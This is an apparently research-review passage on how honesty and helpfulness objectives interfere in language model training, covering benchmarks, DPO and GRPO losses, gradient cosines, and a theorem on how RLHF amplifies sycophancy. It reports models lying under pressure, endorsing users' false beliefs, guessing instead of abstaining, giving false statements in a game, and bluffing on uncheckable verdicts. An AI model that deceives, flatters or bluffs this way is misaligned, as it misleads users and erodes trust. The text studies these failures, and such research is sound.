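# Gradient and weight-space interference between honesty and helpfulness objectives in language model training

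## Honesty and helpfulness as training objectives, and where they can conflict

Developers first train large language models to predict text, then train them further to give useful and honest answers. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) summed up the goals as "helpful, honest, and harmless" and expected the best behaviour to involve a compromise between them. Their example was a user who wants help with something harmful, and they said less about a user who wants to hear something false. Training for honesty and training for helpfulness change the same weights, so one can in principle undo the effects of the other. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether it is inevitable.

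Suppose a user plans to open a talk tomorrow with the claim that humans use only ten per cent of their brains, and asks the model to confirm it. The claim is a myth, and a capable model will normally represent it as one, but agreement would please the user and a correction might not. If the same user asks why a spreadsheet formula returns an error, they want the accurate diagnosis, and a false one would not please them.

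Even in the brain example, whether honesty and helpfulness conflict depends on what helpfulness means. A user who is about to repeat a myth to an audience needs the correction, so the honest answer is also the one that serves the user's needs. The two objectives diverge when helpfulness means the user's immediate approval, which is usually what training can measure.

### Terms

Honesty means saying what the model itself represents as true and admitting when it does not know, whereas truthfulness means saying what is in fact true. A model that has learned an error and sincerely repeats it is honest but untruthful. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the same distinction between dishonesty, where a system states something it assesses to be false, and incompetence, where it states a falsehood it assesses to be true. It adds that honesty has no operational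 definition where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true.

Helpfulness means doing what the user needs, but studies often define it more narrowly. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), which builds prompts that set one value against another, defines it as solving the user's stated task effectively. The ten-per-cent user's stated task is to have the claim confirmed, so this definition creates a conflict with honesty before any training starts.

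Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) defines it strictly as agreement with a claim the model can identify as false, and therefore keeps only facts that the model judges correctly. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three looser measures: how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, how often it mirrors the user's opinions on subjects such as politics, and how far it protects the user's self-image by validating feelings, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise. Only the first of these three bears directly on honesty, since a model can mirror an opinion or comfort someone without asserting anything false.

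*How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) uses a game to separate honesty from helpfulness. The model plays a guide who knows what each colour and texture of mushroom is worth. A tourist who doesn't know these values picks one of three mushrooms based on what the guide says, with some randomness in the choice. A true statement scores +1 for honesty and a false one −1, while helpfulness is the reward the tourist can expect after hearing the statement. If spots are worth +1, then "Spots are +1" is true and helpful. "Spots are +2" is false but helpful, because the exaggeration makes the tourist more likely to pick the spotted mushroom. "Red is 0" is true but unhelpful. Many false statements in the game are helpful, but every round also allows a statement that is both true and helpful. A prompt with a tempting false answer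 is therefore not enough to show that the two aims are incompatible.

### What the common tests measure

Many studies report an "honesty" score that measures something else. The most common source is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get a perfect truthfulness score. The test therefore also scores informativeness. In 2021, the best model gave true answers to 58% of the questions and answers both true and informative to 21%. Training studies often report only the multiple-choice version, which compares the probabilities a model gives to ready-made true and false answers and does not test the answers it would write.

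*HaluEval-Wild* (Zhu, Yang and Sun, 2024) measures hallucination, meaning fluent text that is wrong or unverifiable. It uses 500 hard queries that real users sent to ChatGPT, including requests for information the model could not have and questions with false premises. GPT-4 wrote a reference answer for each with the help of a search engine. A response passes if it agrees with the reference or admits that it cannot do what the user asked.

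*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) comes closest to measuring honesty in the sense used here. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues ask a model about a fact three times in neutral terms, add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no, and treat a consistent reply as the model's belief. A separate prompt pressures the model to state the opposite, for instance by requesting a press statement that a true answer would undermine. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, whether or not the statement is true. Among models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation for Dutch government use, found a similar split with its own scores. GPT-5 scored highest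 on factuality (0.76) and lowest on honesty (0.14), while the older GPT-4o scored 0.43 on honesty.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found low agreement between MASK's labels and the verdicts of a judge model that read each whole transcript. In many transcripts that MASK labels honest, the judge identified apparent lies. This disagreement matters less for ranking models than for deciding whether a particular answer was a lie.

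Helpfulness is mostly scored by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a human or model judge prefers a model's answer to another answer to the same prompt. This measures the judge's approval. Zhu and colleagues compared win rates from AlpacaEval, a test of this kind, with their own results. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-Chat 70B had similar win rates (93.4% and 92.7%), but GPT-3.5-Turbo hallucinated on 35% of the hard queries and Llama-2-Chat 70B on 60%. GPT-4-Turbo was best on both measures and the small model Alpaca was worst on both. General ability improves both, so the table is no evidence that approval and accuracy conflict.

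A model that declines to commit itself passes TruthfulQA and HaluEval-Wild, and MASK does not count evasion as a lie, but the same model would lose most head-to-head comparisons. A training run that makes a model more cautious can therefore appear to trade helpfulness for honesty when the model only answers less often.

### From a preference to a change in the weights

A loss is a number that falls as a model's output gets closer to what the trainer wants. In text prediction, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight in the model, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training computes the gradient on a batch of examples, moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on an already trained model, using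 a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. To save memory, many researchers freeze the original weights and train only a small add-on, called an adapter.

Nobody can write down a loss for "a good answer", so developers learn one from comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method. The model produces two answers to a prompt, and a person marks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these preference pairs to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. This objective has no separate term for honesty, so honesty counts only as far as the raters rewarded it. In *Training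 a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) told raters to choose the more "helpful and honest" answer, so even the helpfulness labels in that dataset reflect honesty in some unknown proportion.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the RLHF objective can be rewritten as a loss on the preference pairs themselves:

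$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left(\log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)} - \log \frac{p(b)}{q(b)}\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $a$ is the preferred answer to a prompt and $b$ is the rejected one. The probability of an answer given the prompt is $p$ under the model in training and $q$ under a frozen copy of the starting model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the pairs. At the start, both fractions equal 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is about 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.31 when the preferred answer becomes about 150 times more likely and the rejected one about 150 times less likely. Each training step raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, with more weight on pairs that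 the model still ranks wrongly.

The formula doesn't define "preferred", so a developer can use it with labels for honesty or labels for approval, and the resulting models can differ. To train for several aims at once, a developer can minimize a weighted sum of such losses, one per aim, as in *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that needs no stored pairs. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If one answer in four scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so that answer gets a push of 0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. Many versions also divide by the spread of the scores. If all four answers flatter the user equally and score the same,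 the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### Four places to look for a conflict

Conflict can appear in the labels, the gradients, the weights after training, or the behaviour of the finished model. Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, similarly divide conflict into data, gradient, parameter and distributional conflict. Studies sometimes find a conflict in one of these places and describe it as a conflict between honesty and helpfulness themselves.

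Honesty and helpfulness labels conflict when one answer in a pair is more helpful and the other more honest. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, counted such cases in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated answers separately for helpfulness, honesty and two other qualities. In 18% of the pairs with no tie on either rating, the answer rated more helpful was rated less honest. At the start of DPO training, the two objectives have exactly opposite gradients on such a pair, because swapping the preferred and rejected answers reverses the gradient's sign. But if the disagreeing pairs were a random 18%, the honesty gradient over the whole dataset would, on average, point in the same direction as the helpfulness gradient and be 64% as long. The directions would differ only if the disagreeing pairs had something in common, such as a confident tone that raters find useful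 and that the evidence does not support, and a count of disagreements cannot show whether they do.

Gradients conflict when a small step for one aim worsens the other. Write $g_H$ for the gradient of the honesty loss and $g_U$ for that of the helpfulness loss. A step of size $\eta$ for helpfulness alone changes the honesty loss by approximately

$$-\eta \; g_H \cdot g_U$$

where the inner product $g_H \cdot g_U$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is negative, the honesty loss rises. Dividing by the lengths of both gradients gives the cosine, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (unrelated) to +1 (the same direction). A related measure, coupling, divides the average inner product between two groups of training items by the average within one of the groups. It compares how much a step on one item helps the other group with how much it helps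 the item's own.

Kim and Lee measured a cosine of +0.61 between the helpfulness and honesty gradients on UltraFeedback pairs. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open seven-billion-parameter model already tuned to follow instructions, and took the measurement before training it on the UltraFeedback preferences. At about 71% of the individual weights they examined, at least one of their four value gradients differed in sign from the others. This is less disagreement than chance would produce, since four unrelated gradients would differ in sign at 87.5% of the weights. Lin, Xu and colleagues use a broader definition of interference that covers any non-zero inner product, so even a cosine of +0.61 would count.

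A conflict in the weights appears when researchers train a separate model for each aim and then combine the models, for example by averaging their weights. Interference is whatever the combined model loses on an aim, and it depends heavily on how they combine the weights. Kim and Lee averaged four adapters, one per value, and got a model that scored 67 on a small test of honest answers. When they merged the same adapters by their own more elaborate rule, the model scored 52 before further training repaired it, and its win rate on a test of hard prompts fell from 31% to almost nothing.

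Scores for behaviour can also mislead. Tsoi and Dönmez trained models for helpfulness and honesty together at several weightings, and none improved on its starting point in both. These results may overstate the trade-off, because the models had also become long-winded and repetitive. When the researchers blocked repetition as the same models wrote their answers, both scores rose substantially. It is unclear whether the answers improved or the automatic scorer simply penalises repetition. By contrast, Liu and colleagues compared two models before and after RLHF in the mushroom game and found that both models became more truthful and more helpful.

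Work on networks that learn several tasks at once gives more reason for caution about using gradients to judge whether objectives interfere. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting gradient pairs throughout training and found that the count did not track final performance well. *ForkMerge* (2023) found that an extra task could harm the main one most when their gradients agreed closely, and suggested that a conflicting gradient may help by preventing overfitting. Neither paper studied honesty, but the same caution applies because a gradient describes one small step on the training loss, and what matters is how the model answers new prompts after thousands of steps.

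### Two directions that conflict

A model with only two weights can illustrate a conflict between honesty and helpfulness gradients. Let (3, 1) be the change in the weights that improves honesty fastest, and (−1, 2) the change that improves helpfulness fastest. These are the gradients with their signs reversed, and reversing both signs doesn't change the cosine. The inner product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1 and the cosine is about −0.14, so the two conflict.

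Training on both losses together moves the weights along the sum of the honesty and helpfulness directions, (2, 3). The inner product of this sum with the honesty direction is 9, and with the helpfulness direction it is 4. Both are positive, so a small step improves performance on both objectives.

If the honesty direction is (3, 1) and the helpfulness direction changes to (−1, 0.5), their cosine drops to about −0.71 and their sum becomes (2, 1.5). The sum's inner product is 7.5 with the honesty direction and −1.25 with the helpfulness direction, so the joint step improves honesty but makes the model less helpful. In general, a plain sum harms the objective with the shorter vector when the cosine is lower than minus the ratio of the shorter length to the longer. A report that gives only the cosine therefore leaves out the lengths, which readers also need to judge the conflict.

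Even this harm comes from the weighting. If helpfulness is counted three times, the step becomes (3, 1) + 3 × (−1, 0.5) = (0, 2.5), which improves both aims again. Some such weighting exists whenever neither gradient is zero and the two do not point in exactly opposite directions, so a negative cosine alone does not show a trade-off. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a well-known method for combining conflicting gradients, notes that such gradients "are not detrimental on their own". It attributes the damage to cases where one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss curves sharply, so that a step of ordinary size improves one objective less than the gradients predict and harms the other more.

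A positive cosine doesn't rule out later conflict either. The +0.61 was measured on a model that had not yet trained on these preferences and still had room to improve on everything. The directions can come to oppose each other once the model has made the easy gains.

### The Pareto front

A model faces a real trade-off between honesty and helpfulness only if it is on the Pareto front, the set of trainable models that cannot be made more honest without becoming less helpful, or more helpful without becoming less honest. A model below the front can still improve on both, so any conflict it shows comes from how its developers trained it.

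Experiments can only approximate the Pareto front, using the best of the models that someone trained. *EvoPref* (2026) used evolutionary search to produce a varied collection of models and found a correlation of −0.31 between helpfulness and honesty, with TruthfulQA as a proxy for honesty. The correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness was −0.67. This kind of search can be expected to produce some negative correlation, because it discards models that are worse on every objective and keeps those that are good at one and weaker at another. The −0.31 correlation is also weak, and it concerns truthfulness rather than honesty itself.

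A conflict between honesty and helpfulness would be fundamental if it remained under perfect measurement. Some gains in helpfulness would then require a false statement even if the reward captured exactly what users need and the labels captured exactly what the model represents as true. A kind lie to a frightened patient is the usual candidate. The position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts that such cases arise and argues that honesty should therefore be a fixed constraint on training, never a quantity to weigh against good outcomes. How much this constraint would reduce helpfulness is still an empirical question.

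The rival view is that the conflict is an artifact of training models with raters who reward agreement, datasets that combine several qualities into one label, and scorers that favour confident or lengthy answers. If so, correcting the labels or the reward, while keeping the same model and training method, should make most of the conflict disappear. If the conflict is instead fundamental, better data will allow models to be both more honest and more helpful, but some trade-off between the two will remain whatever the dataset.

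## When a reward pushes a model away from honesty: the theory

If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, RLHF passes that preference on to the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a formula for the size of this effect. The formula describes an idealised model that can assign any probability to any answer, so it isolates the harm a reward can cause without any interference from honesty and helpfulness sharing weights.

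### The covariance theorem

Take one prompt in which the user states a false belief, such as the ten-per-cent brain myth. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$, and $r(y)$ the reward for that answer. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. RLHF looks for the answer probabilities $p$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_p[r] - \frac{1}{s}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

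where the KL divergence measures how far $p$ has moved from $q$. The optimisation strength $s$ is the reciprocal of the $\beta$ in the DPO loss, so a larger $s$ makes it cheaper to drift. The best choice of $p$ multiplies each starting probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$p_s(y) = \frac{q(y)\,e^{s\,r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[e^{s\,r}\right]$$

To see why, we can solve this equation for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes $\frac{1}{s}\log Z - \frac{1}{s}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_s)$. The first term does not depend on $p$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $p = p_s$.

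Average agreement after training is $\mathbb{E}_q[A\,e^{s r}]/Z$. Subtracting the average before training gives the theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_s}[A] - \mathbb{E}_q[A] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[A\,e^{s r}] - \mathbb{E}_q[A]\,\mathbb{E}_q[e^{s r}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_q\!\left(A,\, e^{s r}\right)}{Z}$$

Agreement rises exactly when, among the answers the starting model already gives, endorsement goes together with a high exponentiated reward. For weak optimisation, $e^{s r}$ is close to $1 + s r$. If a share $\alpha$ of the starting answers endorse the belief, the change is then approximately

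$$s\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\bigl(\text{mean reward of endorsements} - \text{mean reward of corrections}\bigr)$$

Suppose 40% of the starting answers endorse the myth and earn 0.2 more reward on average than the corrections. The share of answers endorsing the myth then rises by about 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.048 times $s$, which gives 44.8% at $s = 1$ and 88% at $s = 10$. If every endorsement earns exactly 0.2 more than every correction, the exact shares are 44.9% and 83%.

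The same reward gap has much less effect on a model that endorses the myth only 1% of the time. Its agreement rises by only 0.002 times $s$, because it produces few endorsements for the reward to reinforce. Knowing the subject well therefore gives a model some protection against a biased reward.

Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring answers matter more than the averages. In an example adapted from the paper's appendix, every endorsement earns 1, while 95% of corrections earn 0 and the other 5% earn 5. The average correction earns only 0.25, so weak optimisation ($s = 0.5$) slightly raises the share of endorsements, from 40% to 41%. At $s = 1$ the share falls to 18%, because the few high-scoring corrections now dominate. Mean rewards therefore predict the direction of change better under weak optimisation than under strong optimisation.

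The same pattern appears in best-of-$N$ selection, where a developer samples $N$ answers without changing the weights and keeps the one with the highest reward. If every endorsement outscored every correction, keeping the higher-scoring of two answers would raise agreement from 40% to 64%.

### The covariance as an inner product of gradients

Shapira and colleagues also prove that, as $s$ grows, agreement changes at a rate equal to $\mathrm{Cov}(A, r)$ under the current model. The following derivation, which is not in their paper, shows that this covariance is an inner product of two gradients.

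Give each answer its own adjustable number $\theta_y$, with $p(y)$ proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. The gradient of expected reward then has the entries $p(y)\,(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_p[r])$, and the gradient of expected agreement has the same form with $A$ in place of $r$. Writing $r$ and $A$ as lists of values, one per answer,

$$g_r = F r, \qquad g_A = F A, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}$$

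The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information. It measures how much a small change in the $\theta$ values alters the distribution of answers. An inner product under the Fisher metric puts the inverse of $F$ between the two gradients. Adding the same number to every $\theta_y$ changes no probability, so $F$ has no ordinary inverse, and the pseudo-inverse $F^{+}$ takes its place:

$$g_A^{\top} F^{+} g_r = A^{\top} F F^{+} F\, r = A^{\top} F\, r = \mathrm{Cov}_p(A, r)$$

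If honesty on this prompt means correcting the belief, the honesty gradient is $-g_A$. For a model this flexible, it conflicts with the reward gradient exactly when endorsements receive more reward than corrections on average.

The choice of metric matters when measuring gradients in practice. The plain inner product of the same two gradients weights each answer by the square of its probability, so it can have the opposite sign from the covariance. Suppose a common endorsement (probability 0.5) has reward 0, a rare endorsement (0.1) has reward 1, and a correction (0.4) has reward 0.1. The covariance is +0.016, so agreement is more likely at the RLHF optimum than in the starting model, at least for small $s$. The plain inner product is about −0.007, so a small first step of ordinary gradient ascent on the $\theta$ values would reduce agreement.

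Real models have a limited number of weights and use them for every prompt. In that case, the same algebra gives the covariance between the parts of $A$ and $r$ that a small change in the weights can reproduce. Two behaviours that the reward scores independently can become linked because the network cannot change one without changing the other.

The theorem leaves out the effect of sharing weights across prompts. In its idealised model, the reward on one prompt cannot affect the answers to another. In a real model, a reward for agreeing that the user's holiday plan sounds lovely could also raise agreement with the brain myth, even if the reward on the myth itself is neutral. Learning to correct errors on one subject could also make the model more willing to correct them elsewhere. A biased reward can therefore make a model less honest even when objectives do not compete for weights, and shared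 weights can either spread the dishonesty to other prompts or limit it.

### How raters tilt the reward

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to comparisons between an endorsement and a correction. The gap in mean reward equals the log-odds that raters choose the endorsement, averaged over these pairs, if each answer has a single underlying score that explains the raters' choices and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity. When raters choose the endorsement 55% of the time in every such pair, the gap is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. This slight preference is enough to produce the drift in the worked example.

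However, endorsements can win most comparisons and weak optimisation can still reduce agreement. Suppose 90% of endorsements beat corrections with probability 0.6, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose the endorsement in 54% of pairs, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so weak optimisation reduces agreement. A single score per answer may also fail to fit real preferences. The paper constructs a case with four answers in which the average log-odds favour agreement (+0.32) but the best-fitting reward slightly favours correction (−0.07).

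Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind or supportive, or because they hold the same false belief. People who rate replies to their own questions are especially likely to share any mistake in the question. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on these ratings produces more sycophantic models than using separate raters, but they did not test this. A reward from a reliable checker, such as unit tests for code, avoids the raters' bias, but such a checker isn't available when nobody can verify the model's verdicts.

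### A penalty that cancels the drift

Subtracting a penalty from the reward of every endorsement stops agreement from rising. On a given prompt the required penalty is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{s}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{s r}$ over the starting model's endorsements and corrections. If every endorsement earns 0.2 more than every correction, the penalty is 0.2 and agreement stays at 40%. The penalty scales all endorsements by the same factor, so the reward still ranks them against each other as before. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all models that agree no more than the starting model did, the penalised one is closest to the ordinary RLHF result.

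This penalty only prevents endorsement from increasing, so a model that endorses the myth 40% of the time before training will still do so afterwards. The developer also needs to know which prompts contain a false belief and to detect endorsement reliably. Training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to endorse false beliefs in ways the detector misses, for instance by framing the facts selectively. The paper leaves testing the penalty in practice, including any cost to ordinary helpfulness, to future work.

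### Reward gaps in public reward models

To find out how common these gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took questions from TruthfulQA and other factual tests and added pressure from the user. Some prompts suggested a wrong answer, and others challenged the model's first reply with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored every answer.

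On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the average endorsement scored higher than the average correction. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts. Corrections scored higher on the rest, so this share alone does not establish that training would raise agreement overall. The effect of training also depends on the size of each gap and on how evenly the starting model is split between endorsing and correcting.

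Some of the measured gap may also reflect style. The instructions to support the user probably produced warmer and more assertive answers, and the researchers did not control for sentiment or length. Not every prompt contains a false belief, either. For example, one printed in the paper asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

They then applied best-of-$N$ selection to answers that a separate model wrote without these instructions. Increasing $N$ made the chosen answers more sycophantic on prompts where the earlier scores had favoured endorsement, and less sycophantic where they had favoured correction. This is a mild test because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, but it shows that gaps measured on answers written to instructions carry over to answers written without them. A public version of the model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than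 before, which fits OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

### Grading that pays for guessing

A model can also be dishonest without flattering anyone, by stating a guess as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this begins with text prediction. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but the usual way of grading models discourages this.

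Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Abstaining earns nothing, so a guess with any chance of being right is worth more. Now let a wrong answer cost $L$ points. A model that is right with probability $c$ expects $c - (1-c)L$ points from answering, which is positive only when

$$c > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. With no penalty, answering is worthwhile at any confidence above zero.

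If a developer uses such grades as a training reward, the covariance theorem applies with abstention as the behaviour. Suppose a model abstains in half its attempts at a question and guesses correctly in 20% of the others. Under right-or-wrong grading, weak optimisation lowers abstention by about 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 times $s$. If each error is instead penalised by 1 point, the average score for a guess is −0.6 and abstention rises by 0.15 times $s$.

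Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, could score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contained a hallucination. Developers choose training methods partly by benchmark results, so the grading can influence a model that never trains on the benchmarks.

A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, includes an experiment on 4,326 factual questions. Each of four leading models answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% of all questions and correct answers from 49% to 42%. A ranking by accuracy would therefore place the more cautious version lower, but deducting a point for each error would raise its score from 0.05 to 0.28. The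 other three models showed the same reversal.

When the prompt stated the scoring rule, checking two answers for consistency improved the score at every penalty tested, including zero. At zero penalty the model never abstained, so the gain came from choosing the better of its two answers. Stating the rule alone did not make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so refusing every question would have scored higher.

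*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured the confidence threshold that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, uses when it isn't given one. The model abstained only when its confidence fell below about 39%. By the formula above, a model would use this threshold if it lost about 0.6 points for each error. Right-or-wrong grading rewards less caution than this, but Gemma still answers many questions that it is more likely to get wrong than right.

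The grading argument concerns whether a model answers, not how it words the answer. "Probably 7 March, but I'm not sure" is honest, and a grader that checks only the date would accept it. This wording can also be more helpful. A quiz player wants the best guess, while a pharmacist wants no guess, so Kalai and colleagues point out that no single policy on when to answer suits everyone unless the prompt states a threshold. Stating confidence in the answer eases this problem by letting each user apply their own threshold. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

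### When a false statement serves the listener

Biased raters and crude grading can be fixed, at least in principle. The best argument that some conflict between honesty and helpfulness would remain comes from ordinary conversation. As Liu and colleagues note, people round the time to the nearest five minutes unless the person asking is setting a watch. They also exaggerate, simplify and tell white lies. Because listeners have limited time and attention, a short statement that is literally false can guide them better than a short true one.

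The mushroom game tests this directly. In its first experiment, the model chooses one of 30 statements, each of which assigns a value to a colour or texture. The researchers tested seven models from 2023, with and without asking them to reason in writing first. The table gives the percentage of chosen statements that were true and the percentage that helped the tourist.

| Model | True | Helpful | True, with reasoning | Helpful, with reasoning |
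|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, before RLHF | 41 | 51 | 56 | 87 |
| Llama 2 70B, after RLHF | 59 | 74 | 57 | 94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, before RLHF | 63 | 61 | 55 | 60 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, after RLHF | 91 | 72 | 57 | 83 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98 | 66 | 96 | 73 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 91 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100 | 89 | 100 | 90 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that writing out reasoning shifts models towards helpfulness, often at the expense of honesty. Helpfulness rose fairly consistently, but only Mixtral after RLHF became much less truthful, and Llama 2 before RLHF became more truthful. The Mixtral figures may also be unreliable, because the researchers could use only 63% of its direct replies, compared with 94% of its replies with reasoning.

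Many of the falsehoods were also unnecessary. In one round, the best mushroom was red and striped, with red worth +1 and stripes worth 0. Llama 2 reasoned that it should steer the tourist to this mushroom, then said that stripes were worth +2. A worse mushroom in the patch was also striped, so the false statement did not single out the best one. "Red is worth +1" would have been true and more helpful. GPT-4 generally found true, helpful statements like this, which suggests that the weaker models made false statements because they lacked skill, not because the game required it.

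The second experiment removes this option by giving the model one ready-made statement, which it must either say or withhold. With reasoning and no further guidance, GPT-4 Turbo spoke in 19% of cases, and 94% of its statements were true. When the prompt told it to make sure tourists chose tasty mushrooms and allowed it to lie, it spoke in 37% of cases, and only 44% of its statements were true. The average benefit of each statement was almost unchanged (0.87 against 0.88), so permission to lie let it help about twice as often. Honesty and helpfulness really do conflict here, even with no rater's approval involved, but the conflict arises because the model cannot choose its own words.

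Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) study the trade-off between being informative and being kind in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They describe someone who thinks a friend's cake deserves, say, one star out of five, and the model picks what this person would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The researchers use these choices to estimate how much the speaker wants to seem informative rather than kind, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is most informative. Commercial models that reason before answering scored about 0.2 higher than those that do not. The two groups include different models, such as o4-mini and GPT-4o, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

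This result is consistent with the mushroom game, where being helpful meant improving a decision rather than sparing someone's feelings. When prompted to make the listener feel good, all three commercial model families moved towards the pattern the researchers had predicted for sycophancy, which puts little weight on information and much on how the speaker comes across. The researchers also trained Qwen and Llama models on two preference datasets. Training on UltraFeedback led to more weight on information than training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but the starting model appeared to matter more than the dataset.

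People who want to be both kind and informative tend to call a one-star cake "not amazing", which is true but conveys less than "terrible" would. A model can likewise become less informative in this test and remain honest.

A model that is free to choose its words can avoid most of the conflicts in these experiments. It can say "about five past" or "this is a simplification", and the listener loses almost nothing. But when the benefit depends on the listener believing something false, as with a surprise party or a comforting lie, any honest qualification would spoil the effect. These are the cases that would remain under a perfect reward. They seem to be a small part of what people ask language models for, although none of these experiments measures their share.

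### Telling approval apart from helpfulness

The covariance theorem gives a way to separate the two conflicts. Write the reward as $r = h + b$, where $h$ is how much an answer really helps the user and $b$ is whatever else raters respond to. Let $D$ be 1 for a false answer and 0 for a true one. Covariances add, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(D, r) = \mathrm{Cov}(D, h) + \mathrm{Cov}(D, b)$$

The term with $h$ represents the conflict between honesty and true helpfulness, and the term with $b$ represents the conflict between honesty and approval. Suppose that correcting the brain myth helps the user by 0.3 more than endorsing it, but raters give endorsements a bonus of 0.5. Endorsements then earn 0.2 more overall, and if the model initially agrees 40% of the time, agreement rises by 0.048 times $s$. Without the bonus, it would fall by 0.072 times $s$. Honesty and true helpfulness both favor correcting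 the myth in this case, so the conflict comes entirely from the raters' bonus.

Now suppose that a false statement really helps the listener by 0.2 more and that the raters are unbiased. The drift is again 0.048 times $s$, and the gradients on that prompt are the same as in the biased case. Distinguishing the two cases therefore requires measuring something other than gradients or rewards, namely what the user gained, such as the value of the mushroom the tourist goes on to pick.

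## Gradient measurements in models rewarded for honest or unverifiable answers

The covariance theorem treats each prompt separately, so it cannot predict how much rewarding an answer to one question will change the answers to others. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) measured this effect in small language models in *Honesty Is a Race*. They trained the models with GRPO on tasks where a program can check one verdict but not the other, and used gradients to predict when training would teach a model to bluff. The model earns the reward for an uncheckable verdict whether or not the verdict is true, so this reward stands in for approval, with no human rating the answers.

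### Three tasks with an uncheckable answer

In the code task, the model reads a short Python function and its specification and decides whether the function is correct. Half the functions are correct solutions from MBPP, a public set of programming problems. The rest are copies with one small change that makes them fail. In one buggy copy, a function that should return the n-th term of an arithmetic progression subtracts 2 from n instead of 1. A model that answers "buggy" must give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. A program then runs the original and the copy on that input and compares the results.

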